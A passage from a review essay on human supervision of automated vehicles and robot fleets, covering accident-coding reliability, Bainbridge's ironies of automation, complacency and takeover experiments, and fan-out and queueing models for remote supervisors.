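*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) combines Reason's model with a checklist of management failures and research on errors of judgement. The latent factors in the analysis are largely biases, such as the belief that technology alone will solve a problem. These biases hardly feature in the NTSB's formal statement of cause. Both analyses dealt with the same facts but used different methods and different lists of things to look for.

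Carl Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to classify sources of risk in autonomous systems generally as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic or cultural. Uber's division of work between software and operator would be structural, its weak oversight organisational, and the software's failure to retain Herzberg's earlier positions technological. Epistemic sources concern what people do not know or have misunderstood, and cultural sources concern the attitudes and habits they share. The epistemic category is useful because a company that does not know about a danger needs different help from one that knows and tolerates it. But a classification drawn from one crash provides no evidence about how common each source of risk is.

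Official bodies can disagree in the same way. After the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, NHTSA found no design defect and initially attributed the crash to human error, whereas the NTSB later concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed. Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driver error or designer error*, suggest that "designer error" may be the better description. They argue that the driver had come to expect too much of the system after months in which it nearly always worked. However, the car gave him seven visual warnings on that trip, six of which escalated to a sound. After the audible warnings he returned his hands to the wheel for one to three seconds, so he evidently knew that he was supposed to hold it. He may still not have understood why, but he died in the crash, and Banks and colleagues could only infer what he had expected. In a database, this crash could count as driver error,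 design error or both.

### How far to trust the percentages

One way to test the coding is to have two people classify the same reports separately. The share of reports on which they agree can be misleading, however, when one category is much larger than the rest. Suppose two coders sorted the 100 Australian cases into unsafe acts and preconditions at random, each putting 75 per cent under unsafe acts. They would agree on 62.5 per cent of the cases by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is

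kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the coders agreed on 80 per cent of the cases, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. Their agreement would be slightly less than halfway between the level expected by chance and perfect agreement.

Nobody can calculate kappa for the Australian sample, because one person coded all of it. Williams also relied partly on his own judgement. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS on air traffic control incidents and found low agreement even on its broad categories, although the developers of HFACS have reported better results for the original. In small samples, a few disputed cases can change a ranking. Of the Army's 18 human-error accidents, about six included a decision error and four a skill-based error, so the two groups would be equal if a second coder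 moved one accident from the larger to the smaller.

Coders also know how each case ended, and Appicharla distinguishes two errors that result: hindsight bias, which is exaggerating what those involved could have foreseen, and outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result. Outcome bias can be large. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of cases, telling some that the harm to the patient in a given case was temporary and others that it was permanent. The share of ratings that were "appropriate" was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. If accident coders, who also judge performance from written accounts, have a bias of that size, it would inflate their counts of operator errors, especially in fatal accidents.

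Another problem is that coders can count only the causes that somebody investigated. The Australian authorities had investigated ten of the 290 occurrences, and pilots had reported the rest. A pilot who reports hitting a tree is unlikely to mention the employer's staffing policy, which could explain the lack of organisational causes. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* offers another explanation, that most Australian operators were small firms whose owners flew the drones, so there was little organisation to blame. This is plausible for the early years, but the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

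If an exhausting rota played a part in 60 of 100 accidents, but investigators examined the rota in only one accident in ten, they would find about six cases. A coder who assumes that any factor missing from a report was absent from the accident would then report that rotas contributed to 6 per cent of accidents instead of 60. Errors at the controls are undercounted much less, because investigators usually record what the operator did, even in a brief report.

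Self-reports are also unreliable about the operator. If the Tempe operator's account had been the only record, a coder might have blamed the crash on the logging task Uber had given her, rather than on her phone. Many incidents never reach a database. In New Zealand, operators left more than 85 per cent of drone incidents between 2015 and 2022 unreported, most often because they did not think the incidents were serious enough to report.

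Even a complete and accurate set of accident reports would leave out the hours in which nothing went wrong. Air forces record total flying hours, so they can compare loss rates between aircraft. In the five years to fiscal 2005, the US Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes. But these totals do not show how many hours crews flew while tired or with a confusing display, which is needed to estimate the share of accidents attributable to either factor.

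Some accident researchers have started to include ordinary work in their analyses. *The Accident Network (AcciNet)*, by Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, presents a method for charting how normal performance and failure interact, and it too uses the Tempe crash as an example. Such a chart can show that looking down to log events was part of an operator's normal job.

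## Experiments on one person watching one automated system

Experimenters can create the comparison group that accident files lack. For example, if half the drivers get a warning and the two groups are otherwise alike, a large difference in how many crash is probably due to the warning. Experiments are therefore the best source for a factor's risk multiplier (R), but a poor source for how common the factor is in ordinary work (p), because the experimenter chooses how often it occurs in the study.

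### Bainbridge's argument

Much of this research tests an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine do the routine work and take over when something unusual happens.

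Taking over is hard because manual skill fades without use. An operator who has spent months watching may correct too much or too late when she takes the controls, so the process swings back and forth around its target. She then cannot easily tell whether a fault or her own handling is causing the swings. She needs more skill than usual, since something has probably gone wrong with the process. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their turn at the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing, which an operator who has to act within seconds cannot do.

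Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens there. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

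She also suggested when to rely on a person. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it automatically. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. By this standard, Uber's one-second braking delay is hard to defend.

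Bainbridge's paper argues from examples, and later experiments support some parts of it better than others. The evidence that unused skills fade is thin, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). It describes a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model plane level and on target, then stopped for one to two years. In the first 15 minutes after the break, they did worse than at the end of their practice. Other research suggests that people retain this kind of skill well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. The effect of automation itself is difficult to test, because one group would have to use it for a long time while a similar group agreed not to. Steering a car resembles keeping the plane on target, so drivers may lose less skill than Bainbridge feared, though a supervisor who has to remember a checklist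 for a rare emergency may lose more.

### Steady reliability and missed failures

The evidence on watching is better. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while a program checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the program detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

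After about 20 minutes, participants whose program had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose program varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent. Some people in the constant condition had a program that was consistently poor, so complacency may depend on how steadily a system performs as well as how good it is.

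Designers can hardly make a car less predictable to keep its driver alert. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising the failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid did worse because they still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

When checking the systems was the participants' only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended largely on how people divided their attention. Those with other work to do spent less time checking a program that seemed to need little checking, which is often sensible. The finding supports Uber's original practice of giving the logging to a second person, though that practice would not have stopped an operator from bringing a second task of her own.

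A supervisor with only one task can still become less alert. In another simulator experiment, drivers of a partly automated car watched for hazards for 40 minutes and detected fewer as time went on. They also did worse when the hazards were harder to monitor, and reported high workload and stress. Traffic is probably harder to watch than a few gauges, which may explain why the two experiments had different results. The drivers' reports also suggest that "underload" is a misleading name for this work, because looking for something that rarely appears takes effort.

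A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, as when a driver does not brake because no alarm has sounded, and errors of commission, as when an assistant approves a bad path because the software proposed it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as beginners, that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If so, a company cannot solve either problem just by hiring experienced people and telling them to be careful. Other remedies may work, such as making people accountable for their decisions (discussed in a later section).

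### How much of the task the machine does

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, from fields such as process control and aviation, to examine what happens as a machine takes over more of a task. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

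For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls with every increase. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
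| Workload reported by the person | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance during routine operation but worsened it after a failure. The reduction in workload was less consistent and fell just short of statistical significance. Harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. A plausible reason is that people no longer have to understand the situation once the machine chooses the action for them.

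A Level 2 car is well past this boundary because its software decides how to steer and brake. A remote-assistance system that asks a person to approve the software's plan is also well past it. Asking that person to draw the path instead might keep them better informed, but it would take longer.

The correlations use only rank order, so they show whether performance usually falls but not by how much. The individual experiments also disagreed with one another. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they believe complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. This is a fair objection to using the averages to choose a control room design, but a weaker objection to the general finding, which experiments in several fields support.

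### Attentive drivers who hit an obstacle

The experiments so far fit the common view that automation leads to accidents because people stop paying attention. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether keeping drivers attentive would be enough to prevent accidents. The researchers worked at Volvo Cars, and the 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not develop automated driving. Each participant supervised a self-driving Volvo for about 30 minutes on a Swedish test track, following a robot-driven car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then suddenly swerved around an obstacle in the lane, leaving the participant about three seconds to react. The obstacle was either a full garbage bag or an inflatable model of a car, and it had been briefly visible more than ten seconds earlier.

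The 30 people in the first experiment received short instructions and no reminders to watch the road. They were told that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody crashed.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. The 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away for too long, and half of those in the third experiment were also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel. Everyone in the third experiment had been taught, usually in a classroom, about the car's limitations, including that it could not detect objects on the road. The reminders kept most people's eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) still crashed.

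| Experiment and obstacle | Hands-on-wheel reminders | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, garbage bag | No | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Third, garbage bag | No | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Third, garbage bag | Yes | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Third, model car | No | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Third, model car | Yes | 15 | 5 (33%) |

Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers had seen the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, or realised too late that it would not. Half an hour of good driving had apparently influenced them more than their training. One explained that he had trusted the car because it had made no errors until then.

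*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. Drivers who crashed generally showed surprise, touched the wheel, steered and braked later than those who did not, and some never touched the wheel. Drivers showed surprise earlier for the model car than for the bag, but they put their hands on the wheel and steered at similar times for both. This fits the explanation, because noticing sooner did not make people act sooner. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car, and 95 per cent of them said they had expected it to act.

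However, the drivers reported their trust and expectations after the event. Someone who has just hit an obstacle without reacting may say "I trusted the car" because it is the most obvious explanation, even if she froze. Victor and colleagues also did not test manual drivers. Some of them might have hit a bag that appeared three seconds ahead, so we cannot tell how many of the 21 crashes automation caused.

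The result for hands on the wheel is also less certain than it looks. In the third experiment, 30 per cent of drivers with the reminders crashed, compared with 23 per cent without them. With only 30 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of about 16 percentage points to an increase of about 29. The reminders did not eliminate crashes, but they might have prevented a good number of them, or none.

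### How much inattention explains

Inattention still mattered in these experiments. In the third, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed had looked away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle. This means that six of the nine drivers who looked away crashed (67 per cent), compared with ten of the other 51 (20 per cent), so looking away was associated with about 3.4 times the risk of crashing.

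If the nine had crashed at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 12 crashes instead of 16, so looking away in the last five seconds has an attributable share of roughly a quarter. The estimate is rough because it rests on nine people, and looking away may be partly a result of trusting the car. But it suggests that most of the crashes would have happened even if everyone had watched the road at the end. Pipkorn and colleagues also report that 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road earlier in the drive. Watching the road over the half-hour might therefore have prevented more crashes than watching it in the last five seconds.

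The share is also specific to a test in which reminders had already removed most of the inattention. Without reminders, as in the first experiment, people would have looked away more often, and looking away would probably have accounted for a larger share. The Tempe and San Antonio crashes are closer to that case, because the supervisor hardly looked at the road.

These results weaken the claim that inattention is always the main factor, and they make accident records harder to interpret. A camera can record where a driver was looking but not what she expected the car to do. If she was attentive but failed to act, investigators may record her as inattentive or find no explanation.

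Reminders to watch the road will not correct a driver's false belief that the car will brake, but a direct request to take over might. In related test-track experiments, drivers crashed less often when the automated system issued such a request before the same kind of obstacle appeared. This works only when the software detects that the driver needs to take over, and Ford's BlueCruise gave no such warning in San Antonio.

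### How long drivers take to take over

Takeover time is the time from a takeover request, or from the critical event itself, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages vary widely. In one study, drivers braked on average 0.87 seconds after seeing a red stop sign, while in another they took 19.8 seconds on average when the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

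Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review of 25 studies, which found a mean takeover time of 2.96 seconds. The review also gave the mean for each of the four most common time budgets. A time budget is the time between the request to take over and the point at which the car can no longer drive itself.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
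| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

People evidently use some of the extra time they get, so a slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) also notes that drivers with a longer time budget generally take longer to take over and do it better. Engineers who only minimised takeover time could encourage drivers to grab the wheel before they understood the situation.

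Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, where the experimenters had changed one thing at a time, and also looked for patterns across studies. Both methods showed that drivers take longer when:

- the situation is less urgent
- they are holding a device, such as a phone
- they are doing another task that requires looking
- they have not yet had to take over during the experiment
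- the request is only visual, or there is no request, as opposed to a sound or vibration.

They found no consistent effect of age. The effect of holding a phone or looking at something else supports crash reports' emphasis on distraction. The effect of urgency suggests that takeover time depends partly on how much drivers feel they need to hurry.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could take much longer than the mean to take over, and that collisions happen at the extremes. If takeover times had a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2 per cent of drivers would take more than 7 seconds. A car that allowed 7 seconds would give drivers more than twice the mean time, but they would still respond too late in about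 20,000 of every million takeovers. Martens and Zhang add that the 2019 analysis measured only the speed of the response, not its quality, so a driver who reacted in two seconds and swerved into another car would count as fast.

In the recent simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using automation began their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and left less time before a potential collision. Manual drivers mostly acted in anticipation of the hazard. Automation had little reliable effect on how soon drivers first looked at the hazard. The one significant difference appeared in a pedestrian event that never became dangerous, and the paper reports it as a possible false positive. The delay therefore seems to come after the first look, as it did on the Swedish test track.

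It is less clear how much automation changes what drivers do the rest of the time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis undertaken because existing studies disagreed. Some found that partial automation made mental workload unsuitable, while others found that workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. De Winter and colleagues cite several cases in which automation improved situation awareness, because motivated drivers used the attention they saved on steering to look around. Differences in motivation might explain some of the disagreement.

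### From the simulator to the road

Almost all the studies in the 2019 analysis used driving simulators, and many had only about 20 participants. Simulators let researchers present the same hazard to everyone and change one condition at a time, which makes causal claims possible. But sessions are usually short and participants know someone is watching, which probably makes them more attentive than an owner alone in her car on a familiar commute.

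Failures are also far more frequent in experiments than in service. The drivers on the Swedish track met an obstacle after about 35 kilometres, whereas the driver of a mature system might go for months without having to prevent a crash. If steady performance makes people complacent within 20 minutes, months of it may make them more complacent still, in which case a half-hour experiment will underestimate the effect. Repeated trials make the underestimate worse, because people respond faster once they have already taken over in a session, and on the road usually only the first response matters.

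The lack of real danger could bias the results in the opposite direction. Some drivers who hit the garbage bag said it was a controlled test and hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. A person who believed a child was in the road would presumably have reacted differently.

These biases do not cancel out in any predictable way, so the 28 per cent is not a reliable forecast for real traffic. Comparisons between groups are more likely to carry over, since everyone in an experiment shares the same artificial conditions. Even these comparisons can mislead if an effect fades with time. A reminder that keeps drivers' eyes on the road for half an hour may annoy them after a year, and some owners will learn to pass the camera's checks without paying attention.

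## Experiments and models of one person responsible for many vehicles

The driver of a partly automated car is supposed to watch the road, but a supervisor with twenty vehicles has to turn away from nineteen of them whenever one needs help. The number of vehicles an employer assigns to each supervisor therefore affects how long a vehicle waits for an answer and how much the supervisor knows about that vehicle when she answers.

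### The fan-out estimate

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) defines fan-out as the number of robots that one person can reasonably supervise at a required level of performance. The simplest estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can carry on acceptably without help, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor spends on it when it needs help.

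Suppose that each robot in a delivery fleet can run for 10 minutes between requests, and that each request takes 30 seconds to deal with. Once the supervisor has helped one robot, she has 600 seconds until it needs her again, which is enough time to help 20 others. Counting the first robot, she can handle 21. In general,

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

With 21 robots she would never have a free moment, because 21 interactions of 30 seconds fill each robot's 630-second cycle. She could keep this up only if each robot asked for help just as she finished with the one before. Real robots will sometimes ask at the same time, so the estimate is an upper limit.

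Missy Cummings, the engineer who has argued for regulating remote assistance, and her co-author Mitchell corrected the estimate for time lost in waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time includes the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the supervisor helps another, and the time she takes to notice that it needs help. If the delivery robots wait 10 seconds in the queue and 20 seconds for her to notice them, the estimate falls from 21 to 11. An alarm that she noticed immediately would raise it to 16.

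The correction is a rough penalty. It counts all waiting as time taken from the supervisor, but a robot in the queue is usually waiting because she is busy with another. Queues also lengthen as the fleet grows, so a manager cannot assume that the wait measured with five robots will be the same with eleven.

Neither formula contains a term for mistakes, which is a more serious weakness for the study of disastrous decisions. If a manager pressed the supervisor to answer in 15 seconds instead of 30, the simple estimate would nearly double, to 41, even if her answers became much worse. The required level of performance has to be set separately, and it differs between jobs. Hunt and colleagues note that the limit varies so widely with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that no single number of robots is right for everyone.

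### Utilisation and waiting times

Fan-out says little about how long vehicles wait when a supervisor is busy but not completely occupied. The usual model for this is a single-server queue, in which one person answers requests one at a time, in the order they arrive. If requests arrive at random, and most are short but a few are long (an exponential distribution), then

mean wait = service time × u / (1 − u),

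where the service time is the average time needed to answer a request and u is the supervisor's utilisation. The formula holds because a new request finds, on average, u / (1 − u) requests ahead of it, including the one she is answering, and each of these takes one service time on average. The table applies it to requests that take 30 seconds on average.

| Utilisation | Requests per hour | Mean wait before an answer begins | Requests that wait more than two minutes |
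|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 seconds | 7% |
| 70% | 84 | 70 seconds | 21% |
| 90% | 108 | 270 seconds | 60% |
| 95% | 114 | 570 seconds | 78% |

Going from 60 to 84 requests an hour adds 40 seconds to the mean wait, but going from 108 to 114 adds five minutes. A supervisor needs free time to clear the backlog that forms when several requests happen to arrive together, so a manager who sees that she is still free for 10 per cent of her shift might wrongly conclude that she can take a few more vehicles. At 100 per cent utilisation, the queue would tend to keep growing.

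The formula assumes that requests are independent, so it fails badly when many vehicles need help for the same reason. Suppose a supervisor's only requests in an hour come from 20 cars that all need help at the same moment because of a road closure. If each takes 30 seconds, she is busy for 10 minutes, a utilisation of 17 per cent. For that utilisation, the formula gives a mean wait of 6 seconds, but the cars wait 285 seconds on average, and the last one waits nine and a half minutes. Hourly utilisation would therefore have been a poor warning of a surge like the one in San Francisco.

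Other departures from the model make the wait shorter. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the mean wait would be half as long. In a small fleet, a vehicle that is already waiting cannot send another request, so the queue cannot grow indefinitely. Supervisors who share a queue can cover for one another, although sharing creates other difficulties, which the next section discusses.

The least realistic assumption is probably that the service time stays the same however long the queue is. People who can see a queue may hurry, which would shorten the wait. Someone who recorded only waiting times would count this as an improvement, even if more of the answers were wrong.

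### Too much work and too little

In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, participants redirected missiles in flight to new targets. Their performance declined when they were busy for about 70 per cent of the time.

Queueing offers a partial explanation. If requests took 30 seconds on average, about one in five would wait more than two minutes at that utilisation, which may be too long when a missile is approaching its target. But the mean wait rises smoothly with utilisation, without a jump at 70 per cent, so the point at which delay becomes harmful must depend on how long the task can wait. Most robotaxis can stand still for a minute without endangering anyone, so their supervisors might manage with a higher utilisation if the pressure did not make their answers worse. For a vehicle stopped on a railway crossing, even 50 per cent may be too high.

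Cummings and other colleagues also studied the opposite problem, boredom and distraction among people who had little to do while supervising several simulated vehicles. The queueing formula leaves out delays caused by inattention, because it assumes that the supervisor starts on each request as soon as she is free. If she is busy 10 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that a 30-second request will wait only about 3 seconds on average. But if she is looking at her phone and takes 40 seconds to notice the request, the vehicle waits longer than the average for an alert supervisor who is busy half the time.

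An employer should therefore aim for a utilisation between these extremes, but these experiments do not establish the best level for remote assistants. The best level probably also depends on what supervisors do with the remaining time. A supervisor who uses it to look ahead at the routes of her other vehicles is better prepared than one who has nothing useful to look at.

### One commander and a hundred robots

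The fan-out formula implies that one person could hardly manage a hundred robots if each needed individual attention every few minutes. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) nevertheless concludes firmly that one person can supervise that many. The study covers the final field exercise, in November 2021, of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Small drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base, for hidden markers that stood for bombs, enemies and intelligence. On the main days of the study, one commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

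The commander worked in a separate building and saw the town through a virtual-reality headset. He could start a plan prepared before the mission or order a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then chose suitable vehicles nearby and sent them, and each found its own way. One interaction could therefore occupy many vehicles, so a person can supervise more of them than the formula gives for vehicles handled one by one.

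Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent were above the threshold for overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. This evidence is weaker than it appears because some of the inputs were not measured. Much of the commander's work was probably visual, but an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average visual workload from a model of one person supervising a single drone. The noise meter also kept failing, and they replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

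The exercise had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system since 2017. Other staff changed batteries, watched for danger around the launch area and told the commander which buildings to search. The exercise shows that one expert can give the commands for a hundred robots, but it provides little evidence about whether an ordinary employee could supervise them alone.

The commanders' own accounts are more informative about what made the job hard. One said he felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose the vehicles. The software did not distinguish between real and simulated drones, so at one point he had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew. Both commanders found selecting vehicles this way burdensome, and one called it error-prone. The study does not report how often either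 commander selected a wrong vehicle.

### Thirty delivery drones and seventy-six

Researchers at Oregon State University later worked with Wing, a drone-delivery company, to test whether more drones make a pilot's job harder (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024, *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*). Six of Wing's pilots each supervised deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in the company's simulator for two one-hour trials. The number of drones in the air averaged about 30 in the first trial and 76 in the second.

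The drones took orders, flew and returned without help. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and could pause deliveries to stop more drones from taking off. Pausing took the same command whether 30 drones were flying or 76, so the work did not grow in proportion to the fleet. The pilots clicked on or consulted their displays and other materials about 22 per cent less often in the second trial.

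Their workload, estimated from body sensors on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged about 29 in both trials, below the overload threshold of 60. A computer model the researchers built beforehand had predicted 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger one, even though it assumed that each additional drone would add less work than the one before. An error this large is a good reason to distrust staffing rules based on models that nobody has checked against people doing the job.

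Adams and colleagues overstated their results when they concluded that these "debunk" the theory that more drones worsen a pilot's performance. All six pilots supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, so practice could have hidden some of the extra difficulty. The result also applies only to drones that almost never need individual help. If each drone had sent the pilot a question every 10 minutes, 76 drones would have produced 456 questions an hour, nearly four times as many as one person could answer at 30 seconds each.

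The pilots' worst lapse was failing to react promptly to a change in the weather, and it had little to do with the number of drones. About 52 minutes into the first trial, the text on the weather display changed to show high winds, and the pilots were supposed to pause deliveries. Two minutes later, four of the six had not reacted. More than five minutes after the change, three still answered the researchers' questions as though the weather had not changed.

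Adams and colleagues nevertheless rated the pilots' situation awareness as very good, because they answered more than 92 per cent of such questions correctly. Most of the questions came when the pilots did not need to change what they were doing. In the first trial, seven of the eight wrong answers were about the weather. After the winds rose, the researchers asked each pilot two questions about whether they expected to change or halt operations, and seven of the 12 answers were wrong. The average over the whole hour therefore hid frequent errors at the only point when the pilots needed to intervene.

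The evidence that boredom explains this is mixed. The pilots rated their workload lower in the second trial than in the first, and more of them noticed the change in the weather. They may have learned where to look. The researchers had told them roughly when to expect a weather update, so a pilot on an ordinary shift might do worse.

### Switching between vehicles

Switching from one vehicle to another takes more time than giving an answer. The supervisor has to work out where the new vehicle is and what is happening around it. Meanwhile, her knowledge of the other vehicles goes out of date.

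Even a short delay of this kind can make waits much longer. A supervisor who receives 84 requests an hour and spends 30 seconds on each is busy for 70 per cent of the time. If she also needs 10 seconds to get her bearings before each answer, she is busy for 93 per cent of the time, and the mean wait rises from 70 seconds to more than nine minutes. A company that recorded only the 30 seconds would still think she had plenty of time to spare.

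In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) observed six professional pilots supervising up to 15 simulated drones that were inspecting buildings. A mixed-reality headset showed each pilot a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, and the pilot could fly one drone by hand while the others continued on their own. With five to ten drones, the pilots stayed aware of the mission and its hazards. With more, they increasingly stopped following the fleet as a whole and dealt with exceptions as they arose.

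This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes the pilot dependent on the software's alarms. The software raises no alarm for a hazard it does not recognise, and the pilot is no longer watching closely enough to notice it. One pilot supervising 15 drones may therefore answer every alert in time and still be a poor safeguard against the failures that matter most.

The design of the display also affects how much awareness pilots lose when they switch between drones. In an early version of FleetScape, the view automatically zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected and followed it. Pilots could take control faster, but they complained that they lost track of the wider mission, so the designers made the view move more gently. If the designers had measured only takeover speed, they would probably have kept the first version.

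### When information adds to the workload

Supervisors have to do extra work to make up for missing information. During the hundred-robot exercise, the radio network slowed down until the commander's display was at least half a minute behind the vehicles. In that time, a drone flying at 5 metres per second would have travelled 150 metres. The commander kept issuing orders although he knew the positions on the display were wrong. He later said, "We were flying blind," and named this as one of the two situations that had overloaded him. If an accident had happened then, a researcher would have had no good way to tell whether workload or missing information caused it.

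Giving a supervisor more information also takes up her time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) found this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, when they designed a display for search drones. Each drone explained its own decisions, for example that it was flying lower and slower because it had detected mist. The researchers showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students taking a course on drone software. When several drones reported events at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check them all.

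Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then changed the display to give a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level. This reduces reading, but it works only if the drones are less confident when they are wrong. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. If the drone had been confident, the new display would have marked it with a coloured border and left out the detailed explanation. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) warn in *GURU*, a paper on software that checks the actions of other AI systems, that a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has not encountered before. Supervisors also most need an explanation in those conditions.

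Reading explanations delays requests more when the supervisor is busier. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds to handle, plus 10 seconds to read an explanation. If the supervisor receives 30 requests an hour, reading the explanations raises the mean wait from 10 seconds to 20. If she receives 84, it raises the mean wait from 70 seconds to 560, as would spending 10 seconds getting her bearings on each request. An employer who improves the display without reducing the number of vehicles per person may therefore replace errors caused by ignorance with errors caused by delay or haste. But a good explanation can also save time if it spares the supervisor from searching through camera views for the same facts.

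Another remedy is to use a sense other than sight. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest that vibrated at different points on the body to signal where a hazard was coming from, in a code that participants practised beforehand. The 18 participants watched one simulated car or drone at a time as up to three other vehicles converged on it. In different trials they used the screens, the vest or both. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and did not report a higher workload.

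They also rated their awareness lower for the drone than for the car, and their workload higher. This is plausible because hazards could come from 14 positions around the drone, including above and below, but only eight around the car. However, the awareness score partly measures difficulty. It adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation was, so a more demanding scene lowers the score even when understanding and available attention are the same. Participants also said where the hazards had come from, but the analysis uses only their ratings, so it is unclear whether the vest made them more accurate or only more confident.

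### How hard the work feels and how well people do it

Experiments by Hunt and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people make more mistakes whenever they feel busier, so ratings like these may not be a reasonable substitute for counting errors. The researchers showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flying in a group, in which one drone vanished partway through. After each clip, the viewer reported the missing drone's colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones ranged from 4 to 24 and changed between clips, so the researchers could test whether, for example, 12 drones were harder to watch after a clip with 20.

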